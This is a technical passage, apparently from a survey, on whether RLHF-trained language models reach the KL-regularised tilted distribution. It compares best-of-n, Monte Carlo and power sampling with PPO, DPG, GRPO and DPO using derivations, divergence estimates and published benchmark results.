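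Pass/fail rewards produce ties. If best-of-n breaks them at random, it returns a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the base model's success rate, and correct answers keep their relative proportions. On each prompt, this is an exact tilt by the pass/fail reward, but the strength of the tilt varies across prompts. Best-of-8 raises the log-odds of success by 2.1 when p is 1%, by 5.5 when p is 50% and by 16.2 when p is 90%. The corresponding values of β are 0.47, 0.18 and 0.06. A policy tilted at a single β raises the log-odds equally on every prompt, so best-of-8 predicts its success rates poorly.

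### The usual drift formula is an upper bound

For continuous rewards, the drift of best-of-n follows from its log-ratio. Write u for F(r). Under the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, its density is n u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. Averaging the log-ratio gives

KL(π_n‖π_0) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. It doesn't depend on the reward or the model, so it appealed to researchers who wanted to plot reward against drift without computing any probabilities.

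Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound for language models, whose outputs are discrete. Their proof assumes a finite number of outputs with distinct rewards. A later proof by Youssef Mroueh, which Aminian and colleagues cite, does not require distinct rewards.

The formula fails when outputs repeat within a batch, because repeated draws add no new options to choose from. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, so its drift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. But the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100, and its value keeps growing with n.

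The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely output, so it is negligible if δ is far below 1/n². Long answers often meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on several prompts with Gemma 9B, an open Google model, using the log-probability of an answer as the reward. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at about n = 20. They propose estimating the drift from the reference model's probability for the selected output, and this estimate was close to the true value in their numerical examples.

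Best-of-2 on the four-output example shows both the error in the formula and the difference from the tilt. The probability that both draws have a reward of 0 is 0.25, and the probability that at least one is output 4 is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. Outputs 2 and 3 split the remaining 0.6525 in a 2 to 1 ratio if best-of-2 breaks ties at random.

| Output | Reward | Reference model | Tilt, β = 1 | Soft best-of-2, β = 1 | Best-of-2 | Tilt, β = 1.21 |
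|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.239 | 0.377 | 0.25 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.435 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.2175 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.177 | 0.079 | 0.0975 | 0.146 |
| Mean reward | | 0.55 | 0.938 | 0.702 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
| Drift (nats) | | 0 | 0.199 | 0.033 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The drift of best-of-2 is 0.134 nats, while the formula gives 0.193. The last column shows the tilt with the same drift as best-of-2, which has a higher mean reward than best-of-2, about 0.867. Best-of-2 also fails the straight-line test, because its log-ratio rises by 1.06 as the reward goes from 0 to 1 but by only 0.30 from 1 to 2.

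Still, the two distributions are close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy has no more drift than a given tilt, and its mean reward is lower by ε, then its divergence from the tilt is at most ε/β. Here ε is 0.019 and β is 1.21, so best-of-2 is within 0.016 nats of the tilt in the last column. At a small β, the same ε would allow a much larger divergence.

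### When best-of-n approaches the tilt

Yang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n and the tilt become equivalent in the limit of long outputs. Their model generates m tokens, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and the reward is a sum of bounded per-token scores. They set n = exp(mδ), where δ is the drift allowed per token. As m grows, the per-token divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with drift mδ goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text, with rewards that add up along the sequence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise says the equivalence holds under bounded rewards and regularity assumptions.

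This offers little reassurance for a practical test. At 0.1 nats per token, the theorem's n is about 22,000 for a 100-token answer and more than 10^43 for a 1,000-token answer. Real rewards also seldom break down into separate scores for short stretches of text.

The theorem limits the divergence per token, which can approach zero even as the total divergence grows. For example, when rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 has a mean reward 1.77 standard deviations above the reference model's, while the tilt with the same drift reaches 1.92. Best-of-16 also shrinks the spread of rewards to a little over half, whereas the tilt leaves it unchanged. In this example, the total divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with the same drift grows from 0.29 nats at n = 16 to 0.67 nats at n = 1,000.

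Simulations by Yang and colleagues, which used randomly generated reference models and rewards, gave more favourable results. The divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 outputs, and below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. But these simulations may be an unusually easy case, because their rewards were logarithms of random probabilities, and the logarithm of a uniformly distributed random number has exactly the exponential shape that Balasundaram and Rameshwar's theorem requires. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a harder example with three outputs, where best-of-n stays clearly below the best reward attainable for its drift until n is about 50.

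*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random batch size equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If rewards r are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model, averaging the best-of-n density over the batch size gives (μr + 1) exp(μ(r − 1)), which is close to an exponential in r. Khalaf and colleagues compared this distribution with the tilt with the same mean reward and found less than 0.007 nats of extra drift at every μ. Because the mean rewards match, the extra drift equals the divergence from the tilt.

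Best-of-Poisson's accuracy comes mostly from the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. Under that assumption, even ordinary best-of-n is within about 0.02 nats of the tilt with the same mean reward at n = 2, and within 0.002 nats at n = 16. Khalaf and colleagues argue that the assumption is not very restrictive, because one can convert any reward r to its percentile F(r). That is reasonable for choosing good outputs, but in a test of a trained policy, the conversion changes the target from a tilt by r to a tilt by F(r). If the training run used raw scores, Best-of-Poisson on percentiles very closely approximates the wrong distribution.

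Aminian and colleagues make the same assumption and also assume that the best outputs attain the maximum reward of 1. They explain that soft best-of-n tends to the tilt as n grows with β fixed, and to best-of-n as β goes to zero with n fixed. If n goes to infinity and β to zero, only the top-scoring outputs remain. They also bound the drift of soft best-of-n by log(n/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−1/β))), which rises from zero at very large β to log n as β goes to zero.

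### When a mismatch with best-of-n counts against the claim

A trained policy may differ from best-of-n and still match what the claim predicts. In the normal example, a perfectly trained policy with the same drift as best-of-16 would have a higher mean reward and nearly twice the spread. A tester who used best-of-16 as the prediction would wrongly reject the claim, when the mismatch would show only that the policy and best-of-n are tilts of the base model by different rewards. BOND trains a policy to match best-of-n, so for a BOND policy the same mismatch would be a failure of training.

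A policy that earns less reward than best-of-n at the same drift cannot be a tilt by that reward at any β, because the tilt has the highest mean reward of all policies with a given drift. The same is true of averages over many prompts, since tilts with one shared β give the highest average reward for their average drift. The formula for best-of-n's drift can only overstate it, so using the formula makes the test more lenient. A policy that still scores lower is definitely not a tilt, but one that appears to score higher may not have beaten best-of-n.

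Both methods must be scored with the reward used in training, because another measure can give different results. Aminian and colleagues sampled answers to safety prompts from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, selected among them with a strong or a weak reward model, and had a language model judge how harmless the selected answers were. With the weak reward model, best-of-n answers became less harmless at large n, and softer selection reduced this decline. A trained policy could therefore beat best-of-n on such a judge's scores because it followed the flawed reward less closely.

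Two distributions can differ even when their curves of reward against drift are similar. Beirami and colleagues plot the distributions that best-of-n and the tilt produce for a reference model with three outputs, of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The distributions visibly differ, but for the same drift, best-of-n beats the reference model's answers almost as often as the tilt does. This is in line with a result by Gui and colleagues on win rates.

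Comparing the proportions among equally rewarded outputs is fairer, because both the tilt and best-of-n with random tie-breaking keep the base model's proportions, whatever the distribution of rewards. Suppose half of best-of-n's correct answers to a math problem use algebra and half use geometry, while 90% of the trained policy's correct answers use algebra. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the policy is not a tilt by the pass/fail reward.

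For graded rewards with a known β, soft best-of-n usually approximates the predicted distribution better than best-of-n does, and it can reuse the same draws. The weights also show whether n is large enough. If one draw has nearly all the weight in most batches, soft best-of-n chooses almost the same samples as best-of-n, and a mismatch with the policy may only mean that n is too small for that β.

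## How close do trained models come when the distance is measured directly?

The most direct test of the claim is to estimate the KL divergence between a trained policy π and the tilted distribution π*. This requires log Z, the logarithm of the normalising constant, which is hard to estimate. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, bounded log Z from above and below and used the bounds to measure how far several trained models were from their targets. A much weaker test, used by researchers in 2025 and 2026, is to sample from a tilted distribution without any training and compare the benchmark scores with those of RL-trained models.

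### Both divergences depend on log Z

The first identity below is the earlier formula for J(π), rearranged. The second gives the divergence in the opposite direction:

KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) − r(y)/β ] + log Z

KL(π*‖π) = E_π*[ log( π_0(y) / π(y) ) + r(y)/β ] − log Z

The average in the first identity is the policy's drift minus its mean reward divided by β. Samples from the policy are enough to estimate it. Estimating the second identity's average also requires samples from π*, which are much harder to get.

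The two divergences respond to different errors, so a policy that has almost stopped producing some outputs can look close to π* in KL(π‖π*) and far from it in KL(π*‖π). In the four-output example at β = 1, π* gives output 4 with probability 17.7%. If a policy gives output 4 only once in a thousand samples and otherwise keeps the proportions of π*, KL(π‖π*) is 0.19 nats and KL(π*‖π) is 0.75 nats. If it gives output 4 once in a million samples, KL(π‖π*) is still 0.19 nats, but KL(π*‖π) rises to 1.97 nats.

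### At an exact match, the importance weights are constant

A simpler check avoids log Z. For each sampled output, compute the importance weight

w(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)

If the policy equals π*, this weight is Z for every output. In the earlier example of a failed run, the probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05 give weights of 5.0, 1.0, 8.2 and 7.4. Under the exact tilt, all four weights would be 2.093. Checking whether the weights are equal is another form of the straight-line test, since log w(y) is r(y)/β minus the log-ratio.

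Varying weights rule out an exact match, but the weights can also be constant across a policy's own samples when the policy doesn't match π*. A policy that never gives output 4 and keeps the other three in the right proportions has a weight of 1.72 on everything it produces. Detecting the error requires an independent estimate of Z to compare with 1.72, or a sample of output 4 from π*.

The average of log w over the policy's samples is log Z − KL(π‖π*), so it is a lower bound on log Z. Over samples from π*, the average is log Z + KL(π*‖π), so it is an upper bound. The gap between the two averages is the sum of the two divergences, and computing it requires samples from both distributions but not log Z. Finding each divergence separately requires a better estimate of log Z.

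### How twisted sequential Monte Carlo bounds log Z

Averaging several weights before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds. The lower bound is the log of the average weight of K outputs drawn from any model with known probabilities. The upper bound is computed the same way, except that one of the K draws is an exact sample from π*. In the four-output example, when the other draws come from the reference model, the expected bounds are 0.55 and 0.94 for K = 1, and 0.63 and 0.85 for K = 2. The true value is 0.738, and both bounds converge to it as K grows.

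When the reference model rarely produces the outputs that are most likely under π*, plain averaging can require a very large K. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the K needed. It generates K outputs in parallel and, at intervals, weights the partial outputs, duplicates those with high weights and discards others. The ideal weight for a partial output depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations of it, the same quantity that reweights single tokens in the exact tilt. Zhao and colleagues train a network, called a twist function, to predict this average.

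Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of Z. The estimate is unbiased even if the twist function is poor, because the last step uses the actual reward. The log of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the procedure places one exact sample from π* among the K outputs and guarantees that a copy of it survives every round of resampling. A poor twist function makes the estimate noisier, which loosens the bounds but doesn't invalidate them.

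Zhao and colleagues first tested the method with a small story-writing model as the reference model and a target that kept only ten-token continuations a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. Plain importance sampling from the reference model generally found none, so its lower bound was useless. Resampling with learned twists eventually brought the bounds together. Using the twists to choose tokens as well did so with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling then made no further difference.

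The upper bound still needs an exact sample. Rejection sampling can draw one in reasonable time if the reward is the log-probability of a fairly common event and β = 1. But when Zhao and colleagues sharpened their toxicity target to the equivalent of β = 0.1, they had no exact samples, so they could no longer bound log Z from above.

Log Z is much easier to estimate for pass/fail rewards. If the reference model's success rate on a prompt is p, then log Z is log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)), so only p has to be estimated. But a policy can improve a lot and still be far from π*. The *Tulu 3* settings replace 1/β in this formula with 200. Suppose training at those settings raises success on a prompt from 50% to 90%. The policy is then at least 19.7 nats from π*, because it still fails 10% of the time and π* almost never does. This minimum holds however the policy divides probability among the correct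 answers, so the strong claim, which uses the stated β, would be badly wrong for this prompt.

### What PPO and distributional policy gradient achieved

Zhao and colleagues measured both divergences on three tasks. In each task, the reward is the log-probability of a specified event and β = 1, so the target is the reference model conditioned on that event.

- **Toxic stories.** TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters, continues "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens. The event is that a classifier judges the text toxic.
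- **Sentiment.** GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, continues "I bought this" for 10 tokens. The event is a one-star rating, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews.
- **Infilling.** TinyStories writes 15 tokens to fit between its prompt and a given 10-token continuation. The event is that the model would go on to write exactly those 10 tokens.

For infilling, the reference model can provide exact samples from the target distribution. It generates 25 tokens, and the last 10 are treated as the given continuation. The first 15 are then an exact sample for that continuation.

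PPO, which is widely used for RLHF, minimises KL(π‖π*). Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(π*‖π) by raising the policy's log-probability on samples from π*, or on weighted samples that approximate it. In both cases, the trained network outputs adjustments to the reference model's log-probabilities. The table gives the divergences in nats, averaged over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

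| Task | PPO, KL(π‖π*) | PPO, KL(π*‖π) | DPG, KL(π‖π*) | DPG, KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Sentiment | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.20 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.01 |
| Infilling | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 14.07 ± 0.50 | 13.27 ± 0.44 | 4.90 ± 0.03 |

A divergence KL(π‖π*) of 0.98 nats means that a typical output from the PPO policy is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under π*, which is a small discrepancy over 20 tokens. For infilling, the ratio is about 260 million, so the policy is very far from π*.

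Infilling is harder partly because one network must learn a different target for every continuation, and the results average over 2,000 continuations. The other two tasks each have a single prompt and target. Ordinary RLHF resembles infilling because every prompt has its own tilted distribution. Length also matters, but it is only part of the explanation, since PPO still had divergences of 0.52 and 1.09 nats, against 0.16 and 0.14 for DPG, in a version with two generated tokens and one given token.

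On toxic stories, PPO had a lower KL(π‖π*) than DPG but a higher KL(π*‖π), which suggests that its samples were mostly reasonable but left out some of what π* contains. The sentiment results don't show this pattern, since PPO did worse in both directions and its runs varied a lot. On infilling, PPO's KL(π*‖π) was lower than its KL(π‖π*), but the first was 2.9 times DPG's and the second only 1.5 times, which again suggests that PPO covered the target less well. But in this task DPG trained on exact samples from the target and PPO trained only on its own samples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of better data.

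Some of the shortfall must come from training rather than the network's capacity. On sentiment, Zhao and colleagues also trained a twist function with the same network design and used it to generate text directly. Its divergences were 0.55 and 0.47 nats, roughly half of PPO's, so this design can represent a distribution considerably closer to π* than those PPO typically reached. The training data matter too. On toxic stories, DPG reached a KL(π‖π*) of 1.51 nats with exact samples and 2.35 with the same number of approximate samples for the same target.

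An error in the estimate of log Z would raise one divergence and lower the other by the same amount for every method, so it would not change how the methods rank on either divergence. Zhao and colleagues report that their bounds were generally tight. The larger uncertainty is how far the results apply to full-scale RLHF, which involves much longer answers, a learned reward model and often a smaller β. Zhao and colleagues also did not tune the number of gradient steps PPO takes per batch. The measurements show that PPO can get within about a nat of the tilt on short, simple tasks but can miss it by a wide margin on a harder one.

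### Sampling from the tilt without training

If RL training produces π*, sampling from π* directly should give the same behaviour. Two methods from 2026 are designed to do this, and their scores have been compared with those of trained models.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to agents that shop online, run simulated science experiments or craft items in a text version of Minecraft. The language model stays fixed. The method usually runs 15 attempts in parallel and, at one or two chosen steps, duplicates promising attempts and drops others. A smaller trained network predicts how much reward each attempt will go on to earn.

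On the shopping benchmark, with Meta's Llama-3.2-11B as the agent, the average score was 0.159 for a single attempt, 0.562 for the best of 15 independent attempts and 0.625 for Agentic Monte Carlo. But with GPT-5.1 on the crafting benchmark, Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.790, lower than the 0.889 for the best of 15 independent attempts. On the science benchmark, Hwang and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, for both the agent and the predictor. With 25 attempts, their method outscored a version of the same model trained with GRPO, though they took the GRPO results from another paper.

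These scores belong to the highest-reward attempt in each batch rather than to samples from π*, so the procedure adds a best-of-n step to an approximate tilt. The exact weights also require the log of the average exponentiated reward, but the predictor learns the simpler average future reward. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the distribution they reweight. If those responses involve chance, the method favours attempts with lucky outcomes, which no trained agent could do by choosing its own actions.

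In *ETS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the learned predictor with brute-force sampling. Their method writes an answer in stages. At each stage it draws M candidate continuations from the reference model, completes each one K times, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to the average of exp(r/β) over its completions. They prove that the output distribution converges to π* as M and K grow. For rewards between −D and D, however, the error bound contains a factor of about exp(D/β), so it is loose when β is small and the number of samples is practical.

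In their experiments, a completion earns a reward of 1 if its final answer agrees with the majority of completions and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't measure correctness because a method that runs at test time can't look up the right answer. The target is therefore the reference model tilted towards agreement, which makes a wrong answer more likely on problems where the reference model usually gives that same wrong answer.

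On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, ETS raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 60.0% to 72.4%, while GRPO training raised it to 69.2%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, ETS raised accuracy from 37.2% to 60.4%, and GRPO raised it to 52.8%. With only 500 problems, the 3.2-point gap for the larger model could be due to chance, but the 7.6-point gap for the smaller one probably isn't. ETS's figures are also the best it achieved within a time limit, which favours it somewhat. Li and colleagues present the higher scores as a success for ETS, and for practical purposes they are. As a test of the claim, the scores suggest that ETS and the GRPO-trained model sample from different distributions, but they don't show which is closer to the tilt by correctness.

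### Power sampling tilts towards likely answers

Karan and Du (2025) use no reward in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete output under the reference model to a power α (4 in most of their experiments) and renormalises. Their sampler starts with a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the rewrite according to the two versions' probabilities under the model. With enough repetitions, the accepted drafts follow the power distribution.

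Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, without accounting for what could follow, whereas the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations.

The power distribution is also an exact optimum of the RLHF objective when the reward is log π_0(y), the reference model's log-probability. Tomihari and Sato (2026) derive this result in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. The exponent α is then 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

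Tilting by likelihood can differ greatly from tilting by the reward of interest. In the four-output example, setting α = 4 raises the probability of output 1, which has the lowest reward, from 50% to 88%. The probability of output 4, which has the highest reward, falls from 5% to less than 0.01%. Outputs 2 and 3 have equal rewards, but the ratio of their probabilities rises from 2:1 to 16:1.

Power sampling helps on mathematics because a good model's high-probability answers tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato show that as α increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that reward and the model's log-probability. As a control, they applied power sampling to a randomly initialised model. Its outputs became more likely under the model, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

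Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on MATH problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training domain.

| Model | MATH500, base | MATH500, power | MATH500, GRPO | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, power | HumanEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 32.9 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
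| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 32.9 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 50.8 | 40.6 | 21.3 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on MATH500. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO hardly improved that model's math performance and made its programming worse.

### Equal scores can hide different distributions

The first identity above uses the mean reward, the drift and log Z, and a benchmark score measures at most the mean reward. A policy that has collapsed onto one of ten equally likely correct answers scores 100%, as the filtered model does, although its divergence from the filtered model is 2.3 nats. Averaging over problems loses more information, since a policy that solves every problem half the time scores the same as one that always solves half of them.

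The MATH500 results illustrate the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 69.0% with low-temperature sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. These three distributions are defined differently, but their scores are within ten points of one another. Low-temperature sampling achieves most of GRPO's gain over the base model's 49.6% without training or search.

A steady score also doesn't show that a sampler has reached its own target. Karan and Du found that accuracy stopped improving after about ten rewriting steps per block of text. But Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, describe this kind of sampler as slow to converge, because it picks rewriting positions uniformly and uses much of its computation where the model has almost no choice of next token. Accuracy could therefore level off well before the distribution converges.

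Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026), which uses sequential Monte Carlo to speed up power sampling, accepts an answer on the science benchmark GPQA only if it can extract an exact multiple-choice letter. The paper attributes differences from earlier results to this stricter rule.

Karan and Du provide the clearest evidence that methods with similar scores can have different output distributions. With one sample per problem on MATH500, GRPO and power sampling differ by less than four points. Karan and Du also computed the likelihood of each method's answers under the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO's answers cluster tightly at the highest likelihoods, while power sampling's are more spread out. The methods also differ on pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. Power sampling does much better than GRPO for k above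 1 and matches the base model at large k, while GRPO's curve flattens.

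## Do training and best-of-n gain the same reward for the same drift?

Plotting mean reward against drift shows how far a trained model has moved from its reference as well as how well it scores. In most published comparisons of this kind, trained models get less reward than best-of-n at the same drift. An exact tilt by the same reward would always get at least as much as best-of-n.

### The curve that no policy can exceed

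Each β gives one tilted distribution and so one point on the plot. Lowering β from a very large value traces a curve that starts at the reference model and rises less and less steeply. The slope at each point equals β, which is the extra reward per additional nat of drift there.

No policy can lie above this curve, because the tilt has the highest mean reward for its drift. Any policy on the curve is the tilt at that point. If a policy earns ε less mean reward than the tilt with the same drift, its divergence from that tilt is exactly ε/β, by the identity for J(π). These results also hold for averages over many prompts, provided the curve uses the same β for every prompt. The weak claim therefore predicts that the trained policy lies somewhere on the curve, and the strong claim predicts that it lies where the slope equals the β in the training configuration.

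A point above the curve indicates an estimation error. For example, a tester might sample the policy at a low temperature, which often raises the reward, but compute the drift from the ordinary probabilities. Averaging the log-ratio per token instead of summing it over the whole output also makes the drift look too small. The curve may also be too low because the tester drew too few reference outputs to find the rare, highly rewarded ones.

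### Normal rewards give a square-root law

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the density of each reward by exp(r/β), so the new density is proportional to

exp( −(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β )

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution, with mean μ + σ²/β and the same standard deviation. The gain in mean reward is therefore σ²/β. For a normal distribution, log Z is μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and the earlier formula for drift gives

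KL(π*‖π_0) = (μ + σ²/β)/β − log Z = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β from the two results gives the curve:

gain = σ √(2 · drift)

With σ = 1, a drift of 2 nats allows a gain of 2, and doubling the gain to 4 takes 8 nats. If σ differs between prompts, the formula still holds for the average gain and average drift when all prompts share the same β, with the mean of σ² in place of σ².

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the same expression is an upper bound on the gain for rewards with "sub-Gaussian" tails, meaning tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The bound follows because no policy's objective value exceeds β log Z. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the gain is therefore at most β · drift + σ²/(2β) for every β, and minimizing this over β gives σ√(2 · drift). As Mroueh points out, the gain can exceed this limit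 only if the reference model's rewards have heavier tails, however good the training algorithm is.

With pass/fail rewards, the curve has a different shape and levels off at a mean reward of 1. On a prompt with success rate p, the filtered model reaches that reward at a drift of log(1/p).

### A straight line during training is weak evidence

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They estimated drift from the log-ratios of samples the policy produced during training. Mean reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of drift, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel. Korbak and colleagues said their Bayesian account did not explain this regularity.

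The normal-reward derivation partly fills that gap by showing that tilts of a model with roughly normal rewards follow a square-root law. But it compares the optima for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked single runs at a fixed β of 0.001. A run would trace the same curve if every update were an exact tilt of the previous policy, because successive tilts combine into a single tilt with a smaller β, but PPO's updates aren't guaranteed to be exact tilts.

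Bai and colleagues give a different explanation that doesn't require tilts. For small policy changes near the reference model, drift grows with the square of the change and reward grows in proportion to it, so reward should grow with the square root of drift.

Working this argument out shows how little the straight line proves. Write a slightly changed policy as π_0(y)(1 + εh(y)), where h averages zero under the reference model. To leading order, its gain is ε times the covariance of h and r, and its drift is ε² times half the variance of h. Hence

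gain ≈ ρσ √(2 · drift)

where ρ is the correlation between the change h and the reward. A tilt has ρ = 1. A change with a correlation of 0.5 also gives a straight line, but it needs four times the drift for the same gain. So the informative quantity is the slope of the line, which should be σ√2 for a tilt. The approximation also becomes doubtful at tens of nats, where the change to whole outputs is large even if the change to each token is modest.

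Bai and colleagues suggested that the line might be an upper bound on reward, and Mroueh later proved something close to this. They also noted that selecting the best samples from the initial model scales similarly, so training might behave much like selection.

These runs are evidence against the strong claim, whatever the slope. Drift was typically below 100 nats, so with β = 0.001 the penalty subtracted at most about 0.1 from the reward, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. If rewards were normal with σ = 1, a tilt with a drift of 100 nats would have a β of about 0.07, some 70 times the configured value, so the runs ended far short of the optimum for β = 0.001.

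A single run can also visibly leave the curve. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), drift in ordinary RLHF overshot and then fell, which made a hook on the plot. When a run reaches the same drift twice with different rewards, at least one of the two policies is not a tilt. A variant that spreads the reward over individual tokens earned more at almost every level of drift, so the ordinary run was below the best attainable curve at those levels.

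Varying β and plotting only finished models follows the derivation more closely. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did this for PPO and for a new algorithm that learns the value of each token, measuring drift from the supervised checkpoint on held-out prompts. The two algorithms gave very similar curves on a summarisation task and a dialogue task. Both may have been close to the best attainable curve or fallen short of it by the same amount. We would need an independent estimate of that curve to know which.

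### Trained models usually earn less than best-of-n

Best-of-n is a convenient benchmark because it needs no training and its formula for drift is never below the true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it in the first large comparison. The policies were GPT-3 models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled the training data for smaller "proxy" reward models. The researchers then optimised against the proxies with PPO, measuring drift throughout training, and with best-of-n, calculating drift from the formula.

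Gao and colleagues found reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n. PPO needed much more drift both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, with drift growing roughly as log n. Each PPO step starts from the result of the last, and drift grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a policy also add drift without affecting reward, which lowers ρ in the small-change formula above.

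Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so only the weak claim applies to them, and it fails. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward PPO achieved at a given drift, so the runs without a penalty must have been below the curve. This confirms the failure without relying on the comparison with best-of-n. But Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that the penalty's effect may be particularly sensitive to these settings.

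Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, replaced mean reward with the win rate, which measures how often a policy's output scores higher than a reference output for the same prompt. For continuous rewards, the win rate equals the policy's average percentile F(r), so the policy with the highest win rate for a given drift is the tilt by F(r). Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of comparisons, and Gui and colleagues prove that this win rate is always within one percentage point of the optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% and the optimal policy with the same drift wins 67.6%.

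A policy trained on raw scores has a different target, so it would fall below this win-rate curve even if training were perfect. If rewards are normally distributed and drift is the same as for best-of-8, about 1.2 nats, the exact tilt by raw score wins 86.4% of comparisons, while best-of-8 wins 88.9%. A deficit of two or three points in win rate is therefore compatible with the claim.

The differences were larger in the same paper's experiments. Gui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used an existing reward model as the ground truth for dialogue and summarisation. They compared a model trained to imitate best-of-8 with models trained by DPO and by IPO, a related method that also learns from pairs of answers. The imitation model had a much better trade-off between win rate and drift. DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates drifted further,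 and some nearly doubled the average response length.

Gui and colleagues attribute the extra length to the pairwise loss function. This loss can fall even when both answers become less probable, provided the worse answer's probability falls more, and the freed probability tends to go to very long responses. The reward does not explain the extra length, because best-of-8 used the same judge and changed length very little.

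This experiment is still only an indirect test of RLHF. It didn't include PPO, and the labels always favoured the higher-scoring answer, so they showed which answer scored higher but not by how much. The drift estimates are also weak, because Gui and colleagues made them from a finite sample and found that they missed large differences in length. If the estimates were too low, the trained models were even further below the curve than they appeared.

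Results from new training methods also suggest that standard reinforcement learning can gain less reward than is attainable at its level of drift. Sessa and colleagues report that when they trained Google's Gemma models, J-BOND, the practical version of their method for imitating best-of-n, gained more reward for its drift than standard reinforcement learning did.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the most direct comparison, because it estimates the best attainable curve of reward against drift. The method draws 10,000 outputs per prompt from the base model and reweights them by exp(r/β) for values of β between 0.01 and 10. The reweighted outputs give the tilt's mean reward, the average weight gives Z, and the two together give the drift. At every drift tested, best-of-n was on or near the curve, while GRPO, PPO and DPO were substantially below it.

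Sampling error in the curve is unlikely to explain this result. The logarithm of an average weight is too low on average, so the estimated curve tends to lie below the true one. A model well below the estimated curve is therefore probably even further below the true curve. With 10,000 outputs, the estimated curve also can't extend past a drift of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

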